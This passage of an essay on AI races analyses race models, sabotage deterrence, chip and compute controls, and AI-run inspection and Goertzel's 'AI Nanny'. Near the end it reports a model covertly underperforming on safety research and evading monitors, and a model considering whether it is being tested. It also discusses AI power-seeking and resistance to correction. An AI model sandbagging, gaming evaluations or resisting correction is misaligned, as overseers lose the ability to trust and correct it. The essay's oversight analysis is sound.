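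Armstrong and colleagues did not include a regulator in their model, but one is easy to add. Suppose e = 0.5 and the law forbids both teams from going below a safety level of 0.5. The leader can then choose about 0.7, because the follower would have to break the law to overtake it. The chance of disaster drops from 60 to 30 percent. A legal minimum of 0.8, still short of perfect safety, would let the leader take full precautions, because it can use its advantage to be safer than the law requires.

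### More teams, more enmity, more information

Armstrong and colleagues solved two cases besides the known-capability one. In the first, each team knows only its own capability, written x below. In the second, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought the second case was close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

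When teams have no information about anyone's capabilities, including their own, each has the same chance of winning, 1/n, and all choose the same safety level, s. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount k raises its chance of winning by k/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win, so this raises its expected payoff by kse/μ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by k/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). Similar reasoning gives the other results.

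| What the teams know | Safety level of the winner | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) |
| Their own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] |
| Everyone's capability | d/e | 1 − μ/[(n + 1)e] |

These formulas apply while μ is below en, en − e + 1 and e respectively. Above those limits the risk is:

- zero when nobody knows anything;
- (en − e + 1)^n / [(n + 1)μ^n] when teams know only their own capability;
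- 1 − μ/[(n + 1)e] + (μ − e)^(n + 1) / [(n + 1)eμ^n] when everyone's capability is known.

Here is what the formulas give for some particular races:

| Teams | Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | Know nothing | Know their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
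| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous, and a larger role for skill makes it safer. Extra teams usually add danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, with e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the risk is about 2 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five. Only weak teams take risks then, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

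Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind doesn't know whether it needs to cut corners. Once teams know their own capabilities, sharing that information makes the race safer if skill matters little and enmity is low. If skill matters more or enmity is higher, the race is safer when they keep it secret.

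This complicates the case for a treaty, because inspectors would learn how far each country had got. If the agreement then broke down, the countries would race with better information than before. Armstrong and colleagues accepted that secrecy can also prevent the trust that an agreement needs. Their other suggestions were less likely to backfire: governments could build trust, share discoveries, merge projects, and favor research in which recklessness brings little advantage.

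### What the model leaves out

The model can show whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, though even that depends on some strong simplifications. Its percentages are not predictions about real AI, because nobody can measure capability, safety or enmity on the model's scales.

Every team in the model knows how dangerous its choices are, whereas real developers disagree about the danger. Shulman and Armstrong expected the most optimistic developers to move fastest. Teams in the model also can't spend more money, hire a rival's staff, steal its work, or attack it. There is only one race, and the winner's AI either succeeds completely or causes a disaster, so nobody can learn from a small accident. Armstrong and colleagues noted that the model could be extended to include less precise information, different levels of enmity, or choices made over time.

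The assumption that safety always slows a team down is also doubtful. A reader in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that developers need at least some kinds of safety for a system to work in the real world. A company that sells an unreliable assistant will lose customers. This objection applies well to faults that users notice, but not much to the AI that Yudkowsky and colleagues described, which behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop doing so.

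### Does restraint help the worst states?

McGinnis argued more directly for staying in the race, writing that governments could not regulate AI research "without empowering the worst nations on earth". He believed that the United States had a special interest in world peace because it gained so much from trade, and that advanced industrial countries would take the dangers of AI more seriously than others. He therefore wanted the United States to deploy robotic weapons and fund research into safe AGI.

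Some people in the American military seem to have reasoned similarly. In a footnote to *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes discussing an intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at the US Military Academy at West Point. When somebody asked whether the government might try to prevent one, they agreed that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Chalmers added that, by this reasoning, the American government would see Chinese AI as far riskier than its own. One conversation at a military college is weak evidence of what a president would do, but it shows how naturally people trained in national security arrived at the argument.

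McGinnis predicts that the rival will win and judges that this would be worse than racing. The two-team example helps separate these claims. Suppose again that the leader is ahead by 0.2 and e = 0.5, but the law now binds only the leader. If it requires a safety level of 0.5, the follower wins with a level of about 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 70 percent, which supports McGinnis. But if the law requires full precautions, the follower can win with a safety level of nearly 0.8, because the leader no longer puts pressure on it, and the chance of disaster falls to about 20 percent.

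The leader's own expected value is then 0.4, the same as if it had raced and won. If its lead were only 0.1, it would do better by giving up (0.45) than by racing (0.2). These results assume the follower is sensible enough to use the extra time for safety, which McGinnis would not have granted. They also change if the rival is terrible, since a leader that gives up gets nothing at e = 1. So McGinnis needs to show that a rival's success would be nearly as bad as a disaster, which is a much stronger claim than that the rival is worse than the United States.

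The argument may also be self-fulfilling. A government that believes its rivals are the worst nations on earth has a high level of enmity, e, which in the model leads both sides to drop their precautions.

In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Brian Tomasik, who wrote about reducing future suffering, expected governments to take over AGI research eventually, since their militaries would not leave such a powerful technology in private hands. A friend warned him that publicizing the idea of an arms race might start one early. Tomasik thought the risk was small because superhuman AI was already familiar from films, and governments that thought about it decades ahead would have time to negotiate before they fell far behind.

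He also argued that a race between two governments could easily be better than a "Wild West" of a dozen private developers, because two governments can bargain. But he cited a 1986 study of the Cold War by Ted Greenwood, who found no arms agreement that had stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and could build during the agreement's term.

### Striking before the rival finishes

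In the model, a team that falls behind can only cut its precautions. The economist James Miller pointed out in his 2012 book *Singularity Rising* that a country could also attack. He quoted the argument in a comment on *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, the forum version of Tomasik's essay.

Miller assumed that the first country with an obedient superintelligence would control everything, including whether its rivals could continue their own AI projects. Rivals might understand that haste could destroy the world and still be unable to stop racing. He compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither cheated.

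He illustrated it with imaginary orders from an American president to the generals:

- The Chinese project has only twenty software engineers, and American spies can't get into it. Mutual monitoring would fail because each side would show the other a fake project. The president orders the American team to hurry.
- The Chinese are a few months ahead, but their project is large enough for spies to find. The president orders the military to bomb it, and promises China good treatment later if it does not retaliate.
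- The Chinese are about to switch on an AI that has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and nobody can locate it. The president orders an attack with a thousand hydrogen bombs.

The president in the last example believes that China's retaliation and the fallout will eventually wipe out humanity unless an American AI repairs the damage, and is 90 percent confident of having that AI within fifteen years. The war therefore leaves a 10 percent chance of extinction even if the AI is certain to be safe. If the American AI has an 11 percent chance of going wrong, the total rises to about 20 percent, which is the estimated risk from China's AI, and the president has killed more than a billion people without reducing the risk. The estimate for China's AI comes from the president's own AI team, which is judging a secret project from what the CIA has told it.

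The examples are still useful because they suggest how secrecy affects a rival's choices. A president who can't find the rival project can't order a limited strike on it, and must either race or attack the whole country. Hiding a project protects it from bombs, but it could make a frightened opponent more violent.

All of this depends on a very fast intelligence explosion. In *Miller's Singularity Rising*, Robin Hanson, also an economist, did not see why one human-level AI should become more powerful than the rest of the world combined within weeks. He compared the idea to a James Bond villain whose small staff on a private island invents better weapons than every army on Earth. Weapons take time and resources to develop, and the rest of the world has far more of both. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, Miller conceded that his analysis of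 AGI companies is worthless to anyone who considers such an explosion unlikely enough. The same is true of his first-strike argument, since a country that will be only slightly behind next year has no good reason to start a war today.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A less drastic version of Miller's idea became prominent in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that states would sabotage any rival that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and escalate to bombing a data center. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from a sudden bid for dominance. They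 preferred deterrence to both a voluntary halt and a single government-led crash program.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives reasons why a state might feel so threatened. A group that automated AI research could turn a small lead into a large one, use it to interfere with its rivals' projects, and then build an economic and military advantage that nobody could match. An American superintelligence that escaped control would also endanger other countries. Shulman and Armstrong made a similar argument in 2011.

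Sabotage is more practical now than in Miller's example of twenty engineers, because training the most capable models takes huge data centers that satellites can see. Sabotage also threatens far fewer lives than a nuclear attack. But nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognize a nuclear attack, whereas a state watching a data center from outside can't easily tell an attempt to build superintelligence from the training of an ordinary commercial model. Destroying the building would not destroy the research, and a leader that expects an attack has a reason to hide its work or finish sooner.

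*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that racing defeats its own purpose. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If so, China would have good reason to attack before it lost, so a race raises the risk of war between great powers. A race also raises the risk of losing control of the AI, and winning it could undermine liberal democracy.

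They therefore described the situation as a trust dilemma, unlike Miller's prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race. Which dilemma applies depends largely on how dangerous haste is. The table uses invented numbers to show the expected value to one country. Its own success is worth 1, its rival's success 0.5, and a disaster 0. Countries that make the same choice are equally likely to win, and if both hold back there is no disaster.

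| How dangerous is a race? | Both hold back | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of disaster if one races, 20% if both do | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 30% if one races, 40% if both do | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

In the upper row, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so Miller is right. In the lower row, it should hold back if it is confident that its rival will too. Good inspections could provide that confidence, but in the upper row countries would also need penalties for cheating. Evidence that advanced AI is dangerous could therefore change which game the two governments are playing, as long as both believe it.

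### The race in 2026

American AI companies are now racing each other for customers, and the United States is racing China. Tomasik predicted that governments would take over AI development, but that has not happened so far, and the leading American developers are still private companies.

None of those companies leads for long. On October 28, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in the ranking of the independent tester Artificial Analysis. On November 18, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, but it came third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026).

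China is further behind, but Scher and colleagues put the gap at only about six months in 2025. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the leading model that anyone could download. The best downloadable models trail the top American models by some months. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

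These comparisons use released models. The leading laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so rivals know only part of each other's capability. The real race therefore falls somewhere between two of the cases that Armstrong and colleagues solved.

In their model, the leader's safety level is proportional to its lead, so a small lead means little safety. Companies' behavior fits this only partly. OpenAI paused training for eleven days when a competitor could take first place in three weeks. Moonshot, which was behind, removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. In the model, a follower would not give up capability. But few ordinary customers pay for hacking skills. The model also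 describes the last stage of a race, after which the losers can never catch up, and neither company had reason to think the whole race would end that month.

Armstrong and colleagues would recommend fewer teams, but companies can't simply agree to slow down or merge. Tomasik pointed out that antitrust laws are designed to keep companies competing because consumers usually benefit. Shareholders have little reason to object to the danger, since they would lose no more from human extinction than anyone else but would share in the profits if all went well.

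Whether a six-month lead matters between countries depends on how much AI research machines can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. People still choose the tasks and do the longer ones, so this does not mean that agents do 46 percent of all research. A six-month lead would be worth at most a year of ordinary progress if AI did half of the work, but as much as fifty years if it did 99 percent. The lead that Shulman and Armstrong feared would therefore appear late and quite suddenly, as AI took over the last human tasks.

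That would leave governments unsure until near the end whether they were in an ordinary commercial competition or a decisive race. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND on the competition between the United States and China, considers whether this ambiguous period is more dangerous than the race itself. It also argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to the problem. The ambiguity is especially difficult for a state that relies on sabotage, because striking early may start a war over a commercial product, while waiting for clear evidence may leave only a few months to act.

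## Detecting secret projects and policing them with AI

A rule against dangerous AI research works only if someone can find the people who break it. Around 2012, many writers thought this was nearly impossible, because a secret AGI project might need only a few programmers and some computers. Others hoped that AI could find secret projects, and Goertzel proposed putting an AI in charge of enforcement.

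### The garage argument

McGinnis wrote in 2010 that "artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage." Building a nuclear bomb takes infrastructure and money that few groups besides governments have, and it relies on relatively few technologies, so inspectors know what to look for. AI researchers worked at institutions no richer than colleges, and they might reach AGI by many routes, some not yet discovered. James Miller agreed that an AGI program would be easy to hide.

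Shulman and Armstrong compared AI with nuclear weapons more carefully. A bomb requires rare radioactive materials and large, specialized equipment, whereas AI research requires only skilled people and computing hardware, both plentiful in a modern economy, so they expected checks on an AI treaty to be very intrusive. Goertzel and Pitt expected monitoring to be "next to impossible" once everyone could see how valuable AGI was.

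Sotala and Yampolskiy were less sure, and replied that cutting-edge high-tech research tends to require major investment, which even fairly modest surveillance might detect. The disagreement therefore depended on how much hardware AGI would need, and estimates in 2012 differed by a factor of a thousand.

### What would have fitted in a garage

A good graphics card then cost about $500 and could perform about 1.6 × 10^12 operations per second. At the lowest estimate of the human brain's capacity, 10^14 operations per second, about 63 such cards would match a brain. They would cost around $32,000 and fit in a garage with good wiring. At the highest estimate, 10^17 operations per second, matching a brain would take about 63,000 cards, which would cost $32 million and use about 15 megawatts of electricity. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform only about a tenth as many operations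 per second. These comparisons are rough, but they show that whether a project could plausibly fit in a garage depended on which estimate was right.

The most important AI result of 2012 seemed to support McGinnis. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, built AlexNet, a program that recognized objects in photographs far better than its competitors. They trained it in five or six days on two graphics cards. Thousands of video-game players were buying the same kind of card, so anyone watching for secret AI projects would have had trouble picking out such a purchase.

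These brain estimates are for the hardware needed to run an AGI, and training has turned out to need far more. Companies rarely publish their figures, so several numbers in the table are outside estimates, mainly from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large training runs.

| Model | Year | Training compute | Hardware | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10^17 FLOP | 2 graphics cards | $1,000 for the cards |
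| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 25,000 AI chips | More than $100 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,048 AI chips | $5.6 million for the final run |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Up to 200,000 AI chips | $490 million |
| Largest runs, if trends held | 2026 | 2 × 10^27 FLOP | Unknown | $1 billion |

The last row is an extrapolation that assumes the largest training runs kept growing at the rates Epoch AI found for earlier years, at least fourfold a year in computation and two- to threefold a year in cost. Training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about a billion times as much computation as training AlexNet, so AlexNet's two cards would have needed some 15 million years to do it.

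A training run that size is hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. Repeating Grok 4's training would take 100,000 of these chips almost five months. With cooling, they would draw about 140 megawatts, as much as about 115,000 American homes, so the local electricity company would know about the load.

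Smaller runs would be easier to hide. Reaching 10^25 FLOP, the main threshold in the EU's AI Act, would take 1,000 H100s about nine and a half months. They would draw about 1.4 megawatts and could sit in an ordinary warehouse. A single server with eight chips could reach 10^23 FLOP in a year and would fit in a garage.

Sotala and Yampolskiy have therefore been right so far about the most advanced models, but McGinnis is still right about models some way behind them. He also has a point about research in the narrow sense, because people can discover a better training method through small experiments, as AlexNet's developers did, and inspectors of large data centers would not notice.

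### Controlling the chip factories

Anthony Berglas, a computer scientist, proposed a moratorium on faster chips because governments could watch chip factories more easily than programmers. He argued that a small team of programmers might complete an AGI anywhere in the world, but nobody can make an advanced processor in a garage. He compared chips to plutonium, which governments would not let people use as car fuel even if the car were cheap and safe.

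The 2012 essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, examined the practical side of regulation. It mainly concerned the emulation of human brains on computers, which seemed likely to need enormous computing power, but its argument about chip factories also applies to any AI that depends on hardware.

Fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips, and their number fell with each generation. Twenty manufacturers could produce chips with the old 130-nanometer process, but only five could use the newest one, at 20 to 22 nanometers, because factories had become so expensive. A new factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and by 2012 TSMC was spending more than $9 billion on one. Gwern cites a projection of $26 billion for a later TSMC factory, roughly what the Manhattan Project cost in 2012 dollars.

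Two disruptions showed how heavily computer hardware production depended on a few sites. In December 2010 the voltage at a Toshiba memory-chip factory dropped for about 0.07 seconds. The factory took two days to recover, and the interruption cut world production of that type of memory by an estimated 7.5 percent for the quarter. Floods in Thailand in 2011 hit a center of hard-drive manufacturing and, by Gwern's estimate, delayed the fall in hard-drive prices by about two years.

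A secret chip factory seemed unlikely because such a factory needs huge clean rooms, miles of pipes for purified water, as much as 65 megawatts of power, and a large market to pay for itself. Criminals can make many illegal drugs, by contrast, with simple equipment and century-old chemistry. A secret factory would also have trouble keeping up with the legal industry, assuming that the legal industry was still allowed to progress.

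Gwern was much less confident that governments would cooperate. China's leaders depended on economic growth and tended to regard international agreements as tools that other countries used against them. Slower progress in computing would also hurt poor people, who benefit from cheap processors. Berglas later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI.

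Slower hardware also had a technical drawback. It would delay brain emulation but might leave more time for someone to build AGI through clever algorithms, which could need much less computing power. This worry seems smaller now, because the most capable AI systems have depended on vast amounts of hardware as well as better algorithms.

### Export controls and chips that report their location

The United States began using this kind of control in October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It wanted to stay ahead of China, and American companies could still buy as many chips as they liked. Even so, the policy is the largest test so far of whether a government can limit AI through hardware.

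The results are mixed. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip just weak enough to be legal, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 of them. The United States banned the H800 in October 2023. Smugglers also moved chips through other countries. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many chips in one place could have trained a model as large as Grok 4, but smugglers sold them to many buyers.

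Commercial pressure has also weakened the export controls. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a stronger chip than the H100, to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. A treaty meant to prevent catastrophe would face the same pressure from chip companies.

One response is to make chips report where they are. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for export-controlled chips. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a key that only that chip holds. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but not closer. This method fails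 if someone extracts the key and puts it in a device near the server.

Inspectors can't tell what a chip is doing from its location. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out. Each chip would occasionally record a snapshot of the model in its memory, and the owner would keep records of every training run. Inspectors would pick some chips, retrieve their snapshots and check that the declared training could have produced them. They would have a good chance of catching a large undeclared run by examining only a small sample of chips, because such a run uses many chips for a long time.

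Both methods work best for future chips. Owners of existing chips can keep using them for years, so governments would have to find and register those separately. A secret project could also escape notice by renting computing power instead of owning chips. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that companies such as Amazon and Google already rented it out by the hour. But a rental company can see how much each customer uses, so it could report suspicious customers to a regulator.

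### Published models and cheaper training

Chip controls can prevent someone from training a model, but they do much less once the model has been published. The developer of an "open-weight" model releases its parameters for anyone to download. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. It fits in the memory of one server with eight H100s, even if training it took thousands of chips.

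This brings back much of the garage argument. A person with one server can run the model and train it a little further to remove its safeguards or improve a particular skill. No inspector can find every copy. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models and that removing them later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Those companies were operating openly, so a government could at least identify them.

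The best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so if a closed model turned out to be dangerous, regulators might have less than a year before a similar open-weight model was available everywhere. They would have to stop that model from being published, because finding the copies afterward would be hopeless.

More efficient training causes the same problem more slowly. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, the trend that Scher and colleagues cited. A model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in four years. A developer would then need one eight-chip server for about fifteen months, instead of 1,000 chips for nine and a half months.

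Inspectors who watch large data centers can thus probably catch the first project to reach a dangerous level of ability, but not the hundredth, several years later. The years in between could be very valuable if people used them to learn how to make AGI safe or defend against it. If they didn't, governments would eventually have to watch small groups of people with ordinary equipment, which is what writers around 2012 expected from the start.

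### Watching everyone

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that a surveillance network built only to prevent AGI would be ethically troubling and face major political resistance. But governments and companies were already collecting more and more information for other reasons, and regulators might be able to use it. Shulman suggested that narrow AI and early AGI could sort through data from wiretaps and mass surveillance to check that nobody was building anything more advanced. James Miller pointed out that intelligence agencies were already investing heavily in this kind of analysis.

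Even a very good AI would have difficulty detecting secret AGI projects because they would be rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI reads the messages of 30 million programmers, 100 of whom work on secret projects. If it correctly flags 99 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it reports 99 people who work on secret projects and about 30,000 who don't. Police could investigate them all, but many would be ordinary AI researchers, because their messages would look most like those of people on secret projects.

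In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, the computer scientist Mark Miller, and Duettmann distinguish three styles of monitoring. In the traditional style, the authorities watch everyone else. Peterson and colleagues expect the authorities to abuse that power, and doubt that existing surveillance is good enough, since it has failed to stop even the illegal drug trade, which is large and moves a great deal of money.

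The science fiction writer David Brin proposed a second style of surveillance in his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*. Brin expected cameras to spread whatever the law said, and wanted citizens to watch the police and officials in return. This could limit abuse, but people would lose much of their privacy. It is poorly suited to finding AGI projects because an office camera would show a programmer typing but not what they are writing. Watchers would also have to see the code, and if everyone could see it, careless developers could copy it.

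Mark Walker, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy also discuss, argued that people would sabotage any system that invaded their privacy too much. He suggested that cameras could automatically remove pictures of people and keep pictures of bombs. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that this could work well, because researchers had repeatedly identified individuals in supposedly anonymous data. Such filtering would work even less well for AI, because the evidence is what particular people know and write.

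The third style uses automatic monitors that keep the data they collect secret unless it meets criteria that everyone agreed on in advance. Peterson and colleagues give the example of ThinThread, which William Binney developed at the US National Security Agency. ThinThread filtered communications and encrypted the data on individuals. The agency could decrypt a person's data only if a judge found probable cause linking that person to a serious crime. The agency canceled ThinThread shortly before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked these protections.

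The example shows that such a system is possible, but also that the people who run it can remove its safeguards. To prevent this, Peterson and colleagues want an open design, simultaneous installation in many countries, and monitors that watch each other. The whole system would have to run on computers that attackers can't break into. They say engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but the world has built a computer industry worth trillions of dollars on insecure foundations and is reluctant to start again.

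### Inspectors that can report only violations

Shulman suggested using machines to check whether countries comply with treaties. Governments dislike inspections partly because a foreign inspector may learn military secrets. A machine could have unlimited access to a country's laboratories but be restricted to reporting violations, so it would not endanger those secrets.

Suppose the inspector sends one signal a day, either "violation" or "no violation". In a year it transmits 365 bits, about as much information as one short sentence. Even a disloyal inspector could not reveal a weapon's design that way. Engineers know how to build a narrow channel like this, and both governments could check that information had no other way to leave the site.

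It is much harder to know whether the inspector's signal is true. If the inspector reports a violation and the accused country denies it, the other country can't ask for the evidence, because the inspector is meant to keep what it sees private. The two governments could agree that an alarm allows a small joint team to visit the site, but each would worry that the other had designed the inspector to raise false alarms. Both would need to examine how it makes decisions, and nobody can yet do this reliably for large AI models. The inspector would also see only the sites it had access to, so a country could build its secret project somewhere else.

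Human inspectors have some of the same problems, and an AI could read millions of lines of code that a human team would never get through. Shulman's idea is therefore useful even if people don't fully trust the AI. The AI could direct human inspectors to the places most worth checking, as long as they also checked some others at random.

Goertzel and Pitt considered a community of AGIs that would police one another. If the AGIs had roughly similar ethics and power, they could correct any member that started to behave badly. This would work better if they could inspect each other's thoughts, so Goertzel and Pitt favored designs that store knowledge explicitly. They admitted that the community would offer no protection against a member that went through a hard takeoff, because it would soon be too powerful to correct. AGIs with similar designs might also share a fault, in which case none of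 them would notice it.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The most ambitious proposal was to have one AI both conduct surveillance and act on what it found. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) argued that nobody could halt technological progress, that smaller and smaller groups would be able to do more damage, and that human regulators would be too slow to stop them. He thought Yudkowsky's Friendly AI seemed far beyond the science of the time, but an AI of limited intelligence might be easier to build and could protect people while they worked out how to create something better.

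The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than humans. Goertzel called this mild, but suggested it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to online and physical surveillance systems around the world. It would also control a massive force of robots and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and automatic systems in people's homes.

Its built-in goals would direct and limit these powers:

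- It would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful goods.
- It would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its ability to carry out its goals.
- It would be strongly inhibited from changing those goals or quickly increasing its own intelligence.
- It would avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
- It would listen to thoughtful people who believed that it had misunderstood its goals.
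- It would hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel chose the comparison with a nanny because a nanny leaves when the children have grown up. He admitted that the figure of 200 years was arbitrary. If humans had not solved the hard problems by then, they could start the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. If they solved them after only 20 years, they would have to wait the other 180, which he thought tolerable because nobody would be dying in the meantime. But "within 200 years" seems to allow an early handover, and he did not say who would decide when it should happen.

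The handover also conflicts with the second goal. Humans are supposed to spend the Nanny's term learning to build a more powerful AI, which is the clearest example of a technology that could stop the Nanny from doing its job. The Nanny would have to permit the research while preventing anyone from completing it too soon. Regulators in 2012 could not make that distinction either, and Goertzel relied on the Nanny's superior intelligence to make it.

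Setting up the Nanny would need something close to a world government. Either one group would install it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would cooperate far more closely than they did in 2011. Goertzel thought governments might cooperate this way once their leaders understood the danger, and that people could build a Nanny in a couple of decades if they really tried. In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, a version of the proposal for academic philosophers, Goertzel (2012) allowed that people might design a Nanny to permanently hold back the "singularity", meaning the runaway growth of machine intelligence.

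### Could anyone trust it?

Goertzel found the idea odious himself, but he answered many objections to it, including that its builders might secretly program it to obey only them. He replied that they would have good reason not to, because other people would suspect it and might capture and torture them for the password. This is not very reassuring, since builders who feared torture could hide the override better or use the Nanny to protect themselves. His other suggestion, an open and democratic international project, is stronger because many independent experts could check the code for a hidden override. But modern AI models learn their behavior from data, so reading the code would not be enough to find a hidden loyalty.

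Another complaint was that someone might discover a fatal flaw after the Nanny took control, when nobody could undo the mistake. Goertzel's entire reply was "Oops." The problem is built into the design, because the resistance to goal changes that would stop a criminal or a dictator from corrupting the Nanny would also stop well-meaning people from correcting it. The Nanny's duty to listen is meant to solve this, but Goertzel conceded that it might misunderstand that duty too. The rule about majority opinion has a similar weakness, because the Nanny itself would judge what people would think if they knew its plans.

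Goertzel also dismissed Omohundro's argument that almost any AI would seek power. He said it applied to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, and the Nanny would have none. However, the argument does not depend on competition. The Nanny would need to protect its position for up to 200 years, so its designers would be giving it the motive that worried Omohundro, and robots it could use to act on that motive.

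The most serious objection is that making a Nanny AI safe might require solving most or all of the problems of Friendly AI, in which case people could build a Friendly AI directly and would not need the Nanny. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both of the Singularity Institute, thought it would require this, according to *Nanny AI* by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg.

Goertzel's partial answer was that the Nanny would stay at roughly the same level of intelligence, so it would not have to keep its values while redesigning itself into something vastly more intelligent, as a Friendly AI would. That removes one very hard problem, but the Nanny would still need a correct understanding of what humans want, since it would be running hospitals, factories and a worldwide police force. Sotala and Yampolskiy said it was unclear how much easier its goals would be to define than those of a freer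 AGI. They thought the proposal had promise but did not know whether anyone could make it work.

Circularity is less of a problem for AIs with narrower jobs. An AI that searches electricity records for hidden data centers doesn't need a theory of human values, and people can check what it finds. Shulman's inspector has to be honest and competent, but it doesn't control any robots. The more an AI can do without human approval, the more of the safety problem its builders must solve first.

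Even the narrower jobs require AIs that do safety work as well as they can. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some safety research than on comparable work and did not disclose this. The company's monitors mostly missed it. An earlier model showed almost no gap, so the problem is not inevitable, but OpenAI did not find its exact cause. An AI treaty inspector that behaved this way might report no violations because it had not looked hard.

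Governments could test for this by planting violations and seeing whether the AI inspector reports them, much as airports send fake bombs through their scanners. The test is informative only if the inspector can't tell it's a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute described a model that, in nearly every alignment evaluation it was given, considered whether it was being tested. Planted violations would therefore have to be realistic enough to fool a very suspicious inspector, and governments would need to keep some human inspectors to check the AI's work.

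## Funding safe AI, open development and ordinary law

An AI inspector or an AI Nanny is useful only if people already know how to build an AI they can trust. Some writers thought governments should pay to develop that knowledge instead of trying to restrict research. Others wanted to develop AGI openly, or expected ordinary property and contract law to keep relations between humans and AGI peaceful.

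### McGinnis's grants

McGinnis argued that an intelligent machine would not necessarily want power. Humans put their own welfare first because evolution favored animals that did, but AI would not have that history. He worried more about AI that was indifferent to people, and thought programmers could fix this by making the AI weigh human values in its decisions. He used "friendly AI" to mean only AI with humanlike abilities that would not decide on its own to harm humans.

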